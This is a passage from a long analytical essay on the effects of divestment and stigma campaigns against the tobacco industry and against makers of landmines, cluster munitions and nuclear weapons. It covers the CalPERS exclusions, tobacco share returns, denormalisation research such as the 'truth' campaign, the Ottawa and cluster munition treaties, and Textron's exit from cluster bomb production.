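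The newest review, *Consultant Review of CalPERS Divestments* (Gellhaus, 2025), covers the period to June 2025. According to the CalPERS transcript, Lauren Gellhaus told the committee when presenting it that only one of the fund's four active exclusions had helped since March 2021. The discussion that followed singled out firearms, so tobacco was probably among the three that had cost money. A speaker for the state's park districts put the loss on all active exclusions at more than $5.7 billion since they began. Tobacco probably accounts for most of that loss, because in the 2022 figures it was the only active exclusion that had lost money since it began.

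CalPERS now campaigns against being forced to divest. In August 2025 it argued that selling shares makes a fund less diversified, has already cost CalPERS several billion dollars and means giving up its "seat at the table" (CalPERS, 2025). But it kept its tobacco exclusion, which was due for another review starting in 2026.

### How the industry fought divestment

Cigarette companies made the financial case against selling long before CalPERS added up its losses. Nathaniel Wander and Ruth Malone studied the industry's internal documents for *Fiscal versus Social Responsibility* (2006). They found that Philip Morris led the response to campaigns aimed at US public funds and tried to present the dispute as one about responsible financial management. The company insisted that trustees had to serve the people whose pensions they managed, not the public, and should put high returns first. Wander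 and Malone counted only seven states that eventually sold their tobacco shares, though these were highly visible.

A trustee who detested cigarettes could still feel obliged to hold tobacco shares. The argument for holding them had a sound basis in law. California's constitution, for example, puts a pension board's duty to its members above its other duties, and local governments still cite that provision when they oppose divestment.

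Campaigners could argue that tobacco was a bad investment, and CalPERS gave that reason for selling its shares in 2000. But that reason depended on the share price. When tobacco shares soared, the fund's own staff had grounds to recommend buying them back, even though smoking was as harmful as before. Harvard's reason for selling would have held however well the shares performed.

### Why tobacco shares fell after 2016

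Evans and colleagues compared nine of the largest listed tobacco companies with their home stock markets, counting dividends as well as price changes. All nine did substantially better than their markets from 2008 to 2016 and worse from 2016 to 2023. In the second period, Philip Morris International fell about 14% behind, British American Tobacco and Imperial Brands 37%, and Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, 51%. The worst results were in Indonesia, where Gudang Garam fell 86% behind and Sampoerna 90%.

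The Tobacco Free Portfolios campaign is unlikely to have caused the falls in tobacco share prices, even though it was founded in 2015, just before they began, because the falls were too large. If a share pays a steady dividend worth 5% of its price, and the pledge makes investors demand an extra 0.012 percentage points of return a year, the price drops by about a quarter of 1%.

Differences between companies also suggest that profits affected share performance. From 2016 to 2023, after inflation, gross profit per cigarette fell by 52% at Gudang Garam and 43% at Sampoerna, the two companies whose shares did worst. It fell by about 30% at Japan Tobacco and South Korea's KT&G, whose shares lagged by similar amounts. Only three of the 161 pledge signatories that Berret and colleagues studied were in Asia.

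British American Tobacco is harder to explain in this way, because its gross profit per cigarette rose. Evans and colleagues warn that sales of heated tobacco and vapes inflate this figure, which includes the profit on them but not the number of units sold. The company's share price also fell relative to its earnings, which could mean that investors had come to dislike owning the company or that they expected its earnings to shrink as governments tightened the rules on smoking.

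In a 2018 valuation for Tobacco Free Portfolios, Maastricht University researchers estimated what the major tobacco companies would be worth under good, neutral and bad forecasts for sales and costs. Actual share prices in mid-2018 lay between the neutral and bad cases, so pessimism about the business was enough to explain them without any extra discount for disapproval of tobacco.

The result also depends on the years chosen. The Canadian investment firm Genus, which has signed the pledge, found that portfolios with tobacco did no better than portfolios without it between 1998 and 2018. CalPERS, which counts from 2001, shows a large loss from excluding tobacco over most of the same period. Genus's earlier start includes years when lawsuits were depressing tobacco share prices, which probably explains part of the difference.

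Philip Morris International's share price nearly doubled between the end of 2023 and the middle of 2025, as sales of its heated tobacco and nicotine pouches grew. Ethical investors did not return in large numbers before the rise. The company's prospects improved, and enough other people were willing to own its shares. An investor who sold in 2016 because tobacco looked like a dying business would have been right for several years and then missed the rebound.

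### Whether any company ran short of money

There is little sign that divestment left any large tobacco company short of money. These companies have long paid high, reliable dividends, so they were returning cash to shareholders rather than raising it from them. British American Tobacco could also afford to take over its American rival Reynolds in July 2017, during the campaign. The clearest sign of strain came in 2020, when Imperial Brands cut its dividend by a third to pay down debt faster, but a company that could no longer borrow would have had to do much more.

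CalPERS's staff drew a similar distinction in their 2021 review, which listed the risks facing each excluded industry. For coal, these included higher funding costs because banks were reluctant to lend. For tobacco, staff listed taxes, lawsuits, tighter regulation and the chance that ethical investing would reduce demand for the shares, but did not mention difficulty borrowing.

Banks could in principle do more damage to tobacco companies than shareholders could, as they seem to have done to coal companies. Some large banks have signed the pledge, including Société Générale and two of Australia's biggest. But only 13 of the 161 signatories in Berret and colleagues' sample were banks, so a profitable tobacco company can still ask many others for a loan.

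Cigarette makers also need less new capital than a growing industry does. Unit sales at the seven companies with complete records fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2023, so these companies had little reason to build more cigarette factories. If raising capital became expensive, companies might first cut back on plants for heated tobacco and other newer products. The effect on health would depend on whether those products replace cigarettes or add to them.

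Shareholders cannot influence a large part of the industry. The nine companies that Evans and colleagues studied sold just under half of the world's cigarettes in 2023. Most of the rest came from the China National Tobacco Corporation, a state monopoly with no outside shareholders.

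## Tobacco: turning the public against the industry

Selling shares was only a small part of the campaign against tobacco. Health officials, doctors, lawyers and activists spent decades telling the public that cigarettes killed people and that the companies had lied about it. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 33.2% in 1980 to 15.1% in 2016, and *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) puts it at 9.1% in 2025.

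In *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions*, Aranda, Vaara and colleagues (2025) traced the tobacco industry's reputation from 1980 to 2016 through 11,007 articles in five large newspapers. They used software to sort the articles into 50 topics, tracked how common each topic was over time, then read 367 articles closely to record who argued what. Critics first established that smoking did harm, then blamed the companies for it, and finally made smoking itself look abnormal. Each complaint added to the ones before it, and the industry contested them all. The method cannot show that bad press made anyone stop smoking, and the researchers do not claim that it did.

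### Establishing harm, 1980 to 1992

Doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer long before 1980, but the attention to nonsmokers was new in the 1980s. In 1984 the Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, said there was "very solid" evidence that other people's smoke had given nonsmokers lung disease. In 1990 the researcher Stanton Glantz reported that nonsmokers who lived with smokers were 20–30% more likely to die of heart disease than other nonsmokers. The flight attendants' association described members with coughs, dizziness and lung disease from working in smoky cabins. Unlike smokers, who had arguably chosen to take a risk, flight attendants were exposed to smoke by their jobs.

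The industry replied mainly through its trade association, the Tobacco Institute, which disputed the science. It obtained the contents of Koop's 1984 report early and circulated a rebuttal that week, reprinting a government workshop's conclusion that passive smoking's effect on the lungs was somewhere between negligible and quite small. Industry representatives also played the issue down, saying the public was happy with separate smoking sections. These tactics helped some doubt persist. As late as 1992, when a reporter asked a board member of the cigarette maker RJR Nabisco whether smoking caused cancer, she replied that she had read the medical facts "on both sides".

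By 1992, nine in ten people polled thought second-hand smoke was harmful. The Tobacco Institute now said that it recognised the risks of smoking, and that practically everyone already knew about them. This second claim helped the companies in court, where they argued that smokers had knowingly accepted the danger. But in the same year the Supreme Court allowed smokers to sue for damages, and attention moved from cigarettes to the companies that made them.

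### Assigning responsibility, 1993 to 2010

Before the 1990s the companies had beaten such lawsuits by arguing that people chose to smoke. Their own files weakened that defence, because a company that had deliberately kept its customers addicted and hidden the fact could hardly say that they smoked by choice. In 1994 members of Congress showed the head of Brown & Williamson scores of company documents which suggested that the company had known nicotine was addictive and had designed its cigarettes accordingly. David Kessler, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), testified that the company had spent years growing a type of tobacco with very high levels of nicotine. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, then accused company officials of destroying documents and suppressing research into safer cigarettes.

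Brown & Williamson portrayed Wigand as a shoplifter and a habitual liar. It warned CBS that it would hold the network responsible for any libel in his account. It also subpoenaed two congressmen and several journalists over documents it said were stolen from its law firm.

Press coverage in this phase peaked around 1998, when the companies settled with 46 states, and again around 2005, when the argument was about smoking bans and cigarette taxes. By then some of the industry's old allies had changed sides. Some restaurant and bar owners supported smoke-free rules, while others predicted losing a quarter of their sales. Tobacco growers, who had long opposed restrictions, began to take public money to stop growing the crop. In 2000, only 17 of 330 farmers who replied to one such offer turned it down. The growers' reasons for accepting seem to have been mostly financial, since one said that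 the market was collapsing and they should get out while there was money on the table.

Philip Morris, the largest company, began to call for some regulation around 2000 and helped negotiate the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Aranda and colleagues see this as a sign that even the industry had accepted some responsibility. A market leader could also have a commercial reason to welcome rules that make it harder for smaller rivals to advertise. The companies could still win important cases, as in 2005, when an appeals court refused to let the federal government recover the profits they had made over three decades of alleged deception.

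### Making smoking abnormal, 2011 to 2016

After 2010 campaigners publicised the fall in teenage smoking, pressed for graphic warnings on packets, and warned politicians against complacency as states cut their anti-tobacco budgets. The tobacco companies often declined to comment. Aranda and colleagues treat this silence as a further sign of stigma, though they acknowledge that newspapers may have stopped giving the companies a say.

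The companies still fought rules that directly threatened sales. They successfully sued over warnings that could have shown diseased organs and corpses. They had less control over their business partners. In 2014 the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes and gave up the revenue, although no law required it to. CVS's decision and the charities' refusal of Philip Morris's grants are better evidence of stigma than hostile newspaper coverage.

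In other industries, harm may not lead to blame and then to new norms, as it did with tobacco. Aranda and colleagues point out that gambling seems to be gaining acceptance even though its harms are well known.

### Does attacking the companies reduce smoking?

Public health researchers use "denormalisation" for efforts to make smoking, or the tobacco industry, no longer seem normal or acceptable. Industry denormalisation campaigns tell people that cigarette companies are deceitful and manipulative, while ordinary health campaigns tell them that cigarettes cause disease. *Tobacco industry denormalisation as a tobacco control intervention* (Malone, Grundy and Bero, 2012) reviewed 60 studies of industry denormalisation. Most suggested that it reduced smoking, discouraged people from starting and made more smokers intend to quit, and greater exposure went with larger effects. Results for some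 other outcomes were mixed. The review excluded broad programmes in which the attack on the industry could not be studied separately, so it is more relevant here than most research on anti-smoking campaigns. But it did not combine the results into an overall estimate of how large the effect is.

The best-known estimate of the size of the effect comes from "truth", a national campaign aimed at teenagers. The American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative, launched it in early 2000 with money from the 1998 settlement. Its advertisements focused on how the industry had manipulated and deceived people. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*, measured its effect with a yearly survey of about 50,000 school students that ran from 1997 to 2002. Some parts of the country had received more of the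 advertising than others, and smoking fell further in those places. A change that affected the whole country equally, such as a national price rise, would not have produced that pattern.

Smoking among the students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22% of the fall to the campaign. That is 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, or roughly one student in 60. This is a large effect for a set of advertisements, though on this estimate most of the fall had other causes. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, smoking had been falling by 3.2% a year before the launch and fell by 6.8% a year afterwards. That comparison alone would overstate the campaign's effect, because the companies had also raised cigarette prices sharply to pay for the settlement.

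The message seems to have mattered as well as the amount of advertising. The industry ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", and Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed young people who had seen that campaign, "truth" or both. Those who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the industry's campaign were more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, though they did not start more often. This is weaker evidence than the dose comparison, since teenagers who remember an anti-smoking advertisement may already differ from those who forget it. A Hong Kong study described by Hanley-Jones, Letcher and Wood (2019), in *The profound effects of the denormalisation of smoking*, has a similar problem. It found less smoking among adolescents who considered tobacco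 companies deceptive, but non-smokers can more easily think badly of the companies.

Ordinary health warnings can work too. The FDA's campaign "The Real Cost" focused on what smoking does to the smoker, and *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) found that it was associated with fewer young people starting. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a review of research on several kinds of policy, reports that most studies of youth media campaigns found that the odds of starting fell by 20–40%. Some of the successful campaigns attacked the industry, and some smaller ones carried other messages. The evidence therefore supports attacking the companies, but does not show that this works better than a good health warning.

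It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, studied 7,502 18-year-olds who had never smoked. Those from areas with more anti-smoking advertising were no less likely to be smoking at 19 or 20. Colston and colleagues suggest that the campaigns may have had only a short-term effect, or may influence people mainly while they are still at school. Their measure combined "truth" with state campaigns, and only 4.5% of the group had taken up smoking, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. But if "truth" mostly delayed people's first cigarette, it improved health less than the fall in school smoking implies.

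Campaigns also depend on continued funding. Florida started its own "truth" programme in 1998 with a budget of $78 million. According to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, the programme was reducing smoking among young people, but the state had cut its funding to $1 million by 2003.

### Comparing disrepute with taxes and bans

Researchers have roughly estimated the effects of the main alternatives. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price usually cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%. When a workplace bans smoking completely, the share of its staff who smoke falls by around 4 percentage points. A complete ban on tobacco advertising may cut consumption by about 6%, while a partial ban does little because companies can shift their spending to advertising that is still legal.

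The "truth" estimate of 1.6 points is respectable compared with these, but the figures aren't directly comparable. One measures cigarettes sold and another the share of employees who smoke, while "truth" was aimed at teenagers. A government can also raise a tax every few years and collect revenue each time, whereas an advertising campaign costs money and may become less effective as audiences get used to it.

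The effects of restrictions and disapproval also overlap. Suppose a city bans smoking in bars and 2% of its adults quit smoking. Some quit because going outside in the rain is a nuisance, and others because they feel embarrassed standing by the door. An estimate of the ban's effect will count both groups, although the second responded to disapproval. Hanley-Jones and colleagues describe smoke-free laws, bans on displaying cigarettes in shops and plain packaging as ways to denormalise smoking as well as restrict it. They also list the exclusion of tobacco from ethical investment funds among the small signs that smoking has become less acceptable.

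Perceptions of what is normal can be badly wrong, so such signs have some scope to change them. In a survey of English schoolchildren published in 2017, 81% of regular smokers aged 15 thought that at least half of their age group smoked. In fact, 6% of boys and 7% of girls smoked regularly. A campaign in Montana told teenagers that most of them were tobacco-free. Afterwards, 10% of teenagers in the counties it covered reported smoking for the first time, compared with 17% elsewhere in the study. The campaign changed what young people thought was normal without making anyone look bad, so a study that attributes a fall in smoking to changing norms has not necessarily found an effect of stigma.

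The timing of the decline does not show how much stigma contributed either. About 42% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, so the rate had already dropped by some 9 points before the struggles that Aranda and colleagues describe. In proportional terms, it fell by about 1.6% a year up to 1980, 2.2% a year from then until 2016 and 5.5% a year since. The fall sped up after 1980, as one would expect if stigma mattered, but it was fastest after the main public battles were over, when many people were vaping instead. Fortune (2026) attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education and changing social attitudes, without estimating how much each contributed. Researchers can estimate what one campaign did over three years, but a precise figure for stigma's share of the whole decline would not be believable.

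### How disrepute became law

The industry's own documents did much of the damage to its reputation, and the public saw many of them only because courts and congressional committees could demand them. So the lawsuits helped cause the industry's disgrace as well as resulting from it. Each release gave the next plaintiff better evidence and made it harder for politicians to defend the companies.

The 1998 settlement turned this into lasting restrictions. The companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on their marketing and close the Tobacco Institute. They also had to publish millions of pages of internal files, which researchers have used against them ever since. But the industry still had political allies. A tougher tobacco bill had failed in the Senate a few months earlier, and the FDA did not gain authority to regulate tobacco until 2009. Public anger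 and embarrassing documents had more effect in the courts, where companies faced specific and very expensive claims, than in Congress.

Outside the United States, distrust of the industry became part of a treaty. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Most governments consult an industry before they regulate it, but under Article 5.3 they should treat tobacco companies as opponents of the policy and limit contact with them. The rule applies even to a company that has behaved well, which makes it a close legal equivalent of core stigma.

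Fitzpatrick, Bertscher and Gilmore (2022), in *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, report that the article has made it increasingly hard for the industry to influence tobacco policy directly. The companies' reaction suggests the exclusion affected them. In a leaked plan for 2014 to 2024, Philip Morris International worried about its "demonization" and made "normalization" a priority. In a company video, an employee complained that whatever the firm said, some people would assume it was trying to promote cigarettes.

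Those people had some reason to be suspicious. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared what the company told the public with what it told investors in 170 web pages, videos and reports from 2012 to 2019. The public material was about science and transformation, while the investor material stressed the strength of the company's cigarette brands. Products the company called "smoke-free" brought in 7.8% of its revenue in 2019.

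The treaty's effect on smoking is harder to establish than its effect on lobbyists. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so Article 5.3 cannot explain the decline in American smoking. Elsewhere, governments adopted the treaty's other measures unevenly. By 2014 the poorest countries had put 45% of the recommended policies into law, and rich countries 70%. More countries have acted since. Evans and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's count of 151 countries with at least one policy at the recommended standard in 2023, up from 44 in 2007.

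### Cigarettes the campaign did not reach

The world smoked about 5.9 trillion cigarettes in 2008 and 4.7 trillion in 2023, a fall of 20% that still leaves nearly 600 a year for every person alive. The trend differed greatly between countries. Altria's sales in the United States fell by about half over the period. Sales rose by more than a quarter at Gudang Garam in Indonesia, where an American campaign gave smokers little reason to think less of their local brand.

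China is the largest gap in the campaign against tobacco. The state-owned China National Tobacco Corporation makes 2.1 to 2.5 trillion cigarettes a year, about half of those smoked worldwide. Western campaigners cannot shame the Chinese government into distancing itself from the company, because the government owns it and receives its profits. China has joined the tobacco treaty, so Article 5.3 requires it to protect health policy from its own state company. Taxes, bans or a change in official attitudes could still reduce smoking in China, but the tactics that worked on American companies do little to bring these about.

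In rich countries, many people have switched from cigarettes to other nicotine products. EIN Presswire's *CDC: Adult smoking hits 60-year low* reports that between 2017 and 2023 the number of American adults who used only cigarettes fell by 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by 7.2 million. Some of the new vapers had never smoked. The change is clearest among the young. In 2024 nearly 15% of Americans aged 18 to 24 vaped and only 3.4% smoked, according to Fox News' *Cigarette smoking in America plummets to historic single-digit low, new study finds*.

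Cigarette companies moved into the new markets for vapes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip. At Philip Morris International, cigarettes fell from 94.7% of combined sales of cigarettes and heated tobacco in 2018 to 83.0% in 2023. At British American Tobacco, the share was still 95.9%. Even if smokers switch completely and the new products prove much less harmful, a campaigner who wanted to end nicotine addiction or put these companies out of business would have achieved little.

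### Stigma on smokers

Some of the stigma also attached to smokers. In *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites*, Sæbø and Lund (2024) analysed two surveys of 7,792 Norwegians in total, from 2011 and 2013, and found that 59.1% agreed that most people think less of a person who smokes. Respondents were asked about other people's opinions, so those who agreed did not necessarily look down on smokers themselves. Smokers who planned to quit were the most likely to agree.

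Sæbø and Lund also review earlier research on what this is like for smokers. Many had a poor opinion of themselves even when they were not smoking, and nonsmokers described them in derogatory stereotypes. Because of smoke-free laws, they smoked in doorways, where some felt as if they were in a pillory. The disapproval added to the burden on people already stigmatised for another reason and on those who had tried to quit and failed.

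The stigma of smoking also falls mainly on people with less money and education. Among American adults whose highest qualification is a high-school equivalency certificate, 42.8% used some form of tobacco in 2024, compared with 18.8% of all adults. In Norway, people of higher social status were more likely to agree that the public looks down on smokers.

The case for accepting this harm is that smoking kills a large share of people who keep smoking, and social disapproval helps some of them stop. If a gentler campaign would have left millions more people smoking, the embarrassment may have been worth it. The finding about Norwegians who planned to quit fits this argument, because feeling looked down on may have prompted their plans. But deciding to quit for health reasons may also make people more aware of what others think.

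Opponents reply that most smokers started as teenagers and that nicotine is highly addictive, so shaming smokers punishes them for something they find very hard to change. Blaming smokers also conflicts with campaigners' argument in the 1990s that the industry was responsible for addiction, and partly revives the industry's old defence that smoking is a free choice. Tobacco companies have also complained about stigma. In 2010 an executive at Commonwealth Brands objected that graphic warnings would serve only to stigmatise smokers. The executive had an interest in saying so, but the harm to smokers is still real.

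The "truth" campaign weakens the case for deliberately shaming smokers, because it directed young people's anger at the companies and still reduced smoking. Smoke-free laws are easier to defend because they protect other people from smoke, regardless of what anyone thinks of smokers. But a campaign that makes smoking rare will also make the remaining smokers more conspicuous, and campaigners can probably soften the resulting stigma more easily than prevent it.

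## Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Unlike a cigarette maker, an arms manufacturer can stop making the product people object to and keep most of its business. Since the 1990s campaigners have used that difference to stigmatise particular weapons without attacking the whole arms trade. Many funds now class landmines and cluster munitions as "controversial weapons", meaning weapons that treaties ban or that harm people indiscriminately, and some funds include nuclear arms. Governments buy the weapons, so a campaign has to persuade armies as well as companies and investors.

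### The ban on landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after the war has ended. In the mid-1990s governments tried to restrict mines through United Nations talks that required every state's agreement, but the states that used mines most would accept only modest limits. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that Human Rights Watch and other organisations founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban.

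Campaigners began by talking about the people mines injured, and survivors have often made the case in person, as they still do. In 2024 survivors joined a protest at a treaty conference in Cambodia against a US decision to send mines to Ukraine. A Mines Action Canada (2026) press release quotes Phongsavath Manitong of Laos, who lost an arm and the sight in both eyes to a cluster munition at 16 while walking home from school. An army can argue that a minefield slows an enemy, but that is a poor answer to someone injured as a schoolchild in peacetime.

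They also chose a simple category to ban. The ban covers any mine that a person's presence, proximity or touch sets off, however modern or reliable. Governments therefore could not keep a supposedly safer model, and an investor could easily check whether a company made the banned product.

The last step was to write a treaty without the great powers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a finished ban. Small and middle-sized countries drafted the treaty with the campaigners, outside the UN talks, so no major military power could veto it. In October 1997 the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize, and in December 122 countries signed. The treaty took effect in March 1999.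 Members may not use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", including war.

The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty banning landmines. Campaigners hoped that disapproval would restrain them anyway, because a government that used mines would embarrass its allies and attract criticism at home. According to Global Rift, even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. The treaty also left mine manufacturers in countries outside it with fewer possible customers.

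### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and then act like landmines. Campaigners formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003 and followed much the same plan. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. It bans using, making, transferring and stockpiling the weapons, and had 112 full members in 2026.

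Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, which held 179 million small bombs. These are real achievements, but the countries that joined were probably the ones that could most easily do without the weapon.

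The effect on countries outside the treaty is harder to see. UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and all but Argentina have joined the treaty. Another 18 countries, all outside the treaty, still make the weapons or reserve the right to. If disrepute alone were enough to end production, more countries outside the treaty should have stopped.

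Singapore is a partial exception. It has not joined the treaty and thinks cluster munitions are militarily useful, but it stopped exporting them in 2008. It also votes for the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out in *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After Voting on Resolution L.49.Rev.1* (2015). In December 2025, 25 countries outside the treaty voted for that resolution. However, voting for it requires little of a government, and Singapore kept its stockpile.

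### From banning the weapon to banning the investment

The cluster munitions treaty forbids its members to help anyone make the weapons. It does not mention investors, but some governments and most campaigners read the ban as covering finance, arguing that a company needs money to run a production line. By the campaigners' count, ten countries had laws against such investments in 2016, a small minority of the treaty's members. Where such a law exists, a fund has to exclude the producers, whatever its managers think of them.

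Elsewhere campaigners relied on publicity. In 2009 the Dutch peace organisation PAX and its partners began a campaign called Stop Explosive Investments. PAX published a "red flag list" of producers, along with the names of the banks and funds that financed them, which gave investors something specific to act on. Companies could also get off the list. According to Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions*, PAX usually removed a company once the company had publicly said it had left the business and PAX had found no evidence of production.

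A company can end the stigma of making cluster bombs by leaving the business. Companies listed as having stopped production between 2009 and 2018 include Lockheed Martin and L-3 Communications in the United States and Roketsan in Turkey.

### Why Textron stopped

The most famous exit was by Textron, a Rhode Island aerospace company whose Sensor Fuzed Weapon was the last cluster munition made in the United States. On 30 August 2016, the company announced it would end production by March 2017. Abramson and Jensen, in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, report that Textron cited "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting sales approved in the "current political environment" in its regulatory filing.

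Textron never conceded that the weapon was wrong. In AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016), a spokesman calls it smart, reliable and lawful. Unlike the campaigners, the company relied on a distinction in US export rules, which since 2007 had allowed sales of cluster munitions that failed less than 1% of the time, provided the buyer did not use them in civilian areas. In Yemen, however, Human Rights Watch (2016) found several that had not met the 1% standard, and documented the Saudi-led coalition using cluster munitions where civilians lived.

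Campaigners gave investors much of the credit. Conn (2016), in *Success for Cluster Munitions Divestment*, treats Textron's exit as further evidence that divestment can change what companies do. PAX had found 49 financial institutions with ties to Textron worth about $12.4 billion, and had pressed many investors to leave. The best evidence on this side comes from a financial analyst, quoted by Conn, who wrote that the weapon had limited how many foreign funds could own Textron shares, and that dropping it might open the company to most of Europe's investors.

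But the analyst was describing a benefit of the decision, not reporting why Textron's managers made it. The $12.4 billion also shows that the company had plenty of backers despite being on the list.

The timing of Textron's exit suggests that it was caused by a shortage of customers. The US government had provided no new money for the weapon since 2007, before the treaty existed and two years before the investment campaign began. After that, Textron depended on foreign buyers such as Saudi Arabia, India and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2016 the US government suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and Textron announced its exit three months later. It had been willing to stay on PAX's list for years while it could sell the weapon abroad.

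But the export limits were partly a result of the weapon's bad reputation. Reports from Yemen had caused a public outcry, and a local journalist and Quaker activists had taken up the subject in Textron's home city of Providence. Human Rights Watch (2016) thought the suspension reflected concern about civilians and fear that Saudi Arabia was breaking the conditions of US export law. In June the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to write the suspension into law, so the weapon still had political support, but no longer enough to make foreign sales dependable. Campaigners probably helped to end production, mainly by making export approvals harder to get. Pressure on investors may have made the decision easier for a company that was already losing orders.

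### Two other companies

Singapore Technologies Engineering, one of Asia's largest arms manufacturers, had made artillery shells that each held 64 small bombs. In November 2015 its chief executive wrote to campaigners that the company no longer designed, made or sold cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines. According to Stop Explosive Investments' *Singapore Technologies Engineering stops production of cluster munitions*, the letter followed frequent questions from investors.

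Those questions may explain the announcement, but they don't show why the company stopped production. Singapore had banned exports seven years earlier. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, the company had already said in 2010 that it made neither weapon for export, which left it with its own government as a customer. We don't know when it made its last shell, and it may have stopped well before anyone asked.

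A smaller decision in the United States is better evidence of stigma. Northrop Grumman, one of the country's biggest arms companies, had acquired a contract to test how long the government's stored cluster munitions would remain usable. In January 2021 it announced it would give up the work (Human Rights Watch, *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions*, 2021). The work was legal and the US government was paying for it, so neither falling orders nor export limits explain the decision well. But the testing was a tiny part of Northrop Grumman's business, and the company remains one of the main builders of nuclear weapons.

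### Nuclear weapons

Campaigners tried to repeat the method with nuclear weapons. Since 2012 PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) have published *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports listing the companies that make nuclear weapons and the institutions that finance them. In 2017 a majority of the world's countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, again without the states that have nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021.

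More investors adopted policies excluding nuclear weapons producers. Medact's *Don't listen to the Naysayers* (2022) reports 54 such investors in 2016, 77 after governments adopted the nuclear ban treaty and more than 100 once it was in force. A later PAX and ICAN count, summarised in Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*, examined the policies of 109 institutions. The number of institutions financing the producers also fell. Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* reports 260 in 2024, a quarter fewer than when the treaty took effect.

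That decline has now reversed. PAX and ICAN's newest report, *Investing in the Arms Race* (April 2026), lists 301 institutions with significant financial ties to 25 producers. They held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds, over $195 billion more than in the previous report. During the year, some institutions said they would adjust their exclusion policies, while many funds were also returning to ordinary defence companies.

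Part of the increase may reflect higher share prices rather than new purchases. The figures also cover whole companies, including civilian businesses such as Honeywell's. Loans and underwriting are a better guide to whether producers can raise new money. These came to just under $300 billion between January 2023 and September 2025, about $30 billion more than in the previous report. These figures show no sign that the exclusions left producers short of finance.

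Nuclear weapons producers have little reason to leave the business. PAX and ICAN put outstanding nuclear weapons contracts at at least $75 billion for Honeywell, $28 billion for General Dynamics and $16 billion for Northrop Grumman. These companies would give up years of work for governments that regard the weapons as essential to their defence, whereas Textron gave up a product that its government had stopped funding. Investors who object to nuclear weapons work also have to exclude some of the world's largest industrial companies.

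The campaign can claim to have influenced one company, Serco, a British outsourcing firm that had helped manage the site that makes the United Kingdom's nuclear warheads. Medact reports that Serco dropped plans to bid for new contracts there after fund managers warned that they might have to sell its shares. This is stronger evidence of investor influence than the Textron case, because the government still wanted the work done and the investors made a specific threat. But such influence may achieve little, since Serco could do without the contracts and other companies could bid for them.

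Banks have often accepted the case for divesting from some weapons and rejected it for others. When campaigners wrote to the British bank NatWest in 2021, it already refused to invest in companies connected to landmines and cluster bombs. The campaigners asked it to treat nuclear weapons the same way, because a treaty now banned them too. But the United Kingdom had given up landmines and cluster bombs and was keeping its nuclear weapons, so agreeing would have meant opposing the government's defence policy.

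### The reversals since 2023

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put the older bans under much greater pressure. Both sides have used cluster munitions, and neither belongs to the treaty that bans them. In 2023 the United States decided to send its own cluster munitions to Ukraine, and it later made at least seven shipments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Monitor*. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 more from Turkey. One of the companies involved is in Bulgaria, which belongs to the treaty.

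Production has also resumed in places where it had stopped. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had left the business, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. The Cluster Munition Coalition found evidence that the United States intends to make them itself again. These decisions support the view that a lack of orders did much to keep manufacturers out, since Israel agreed to supply a large customer once one returned.

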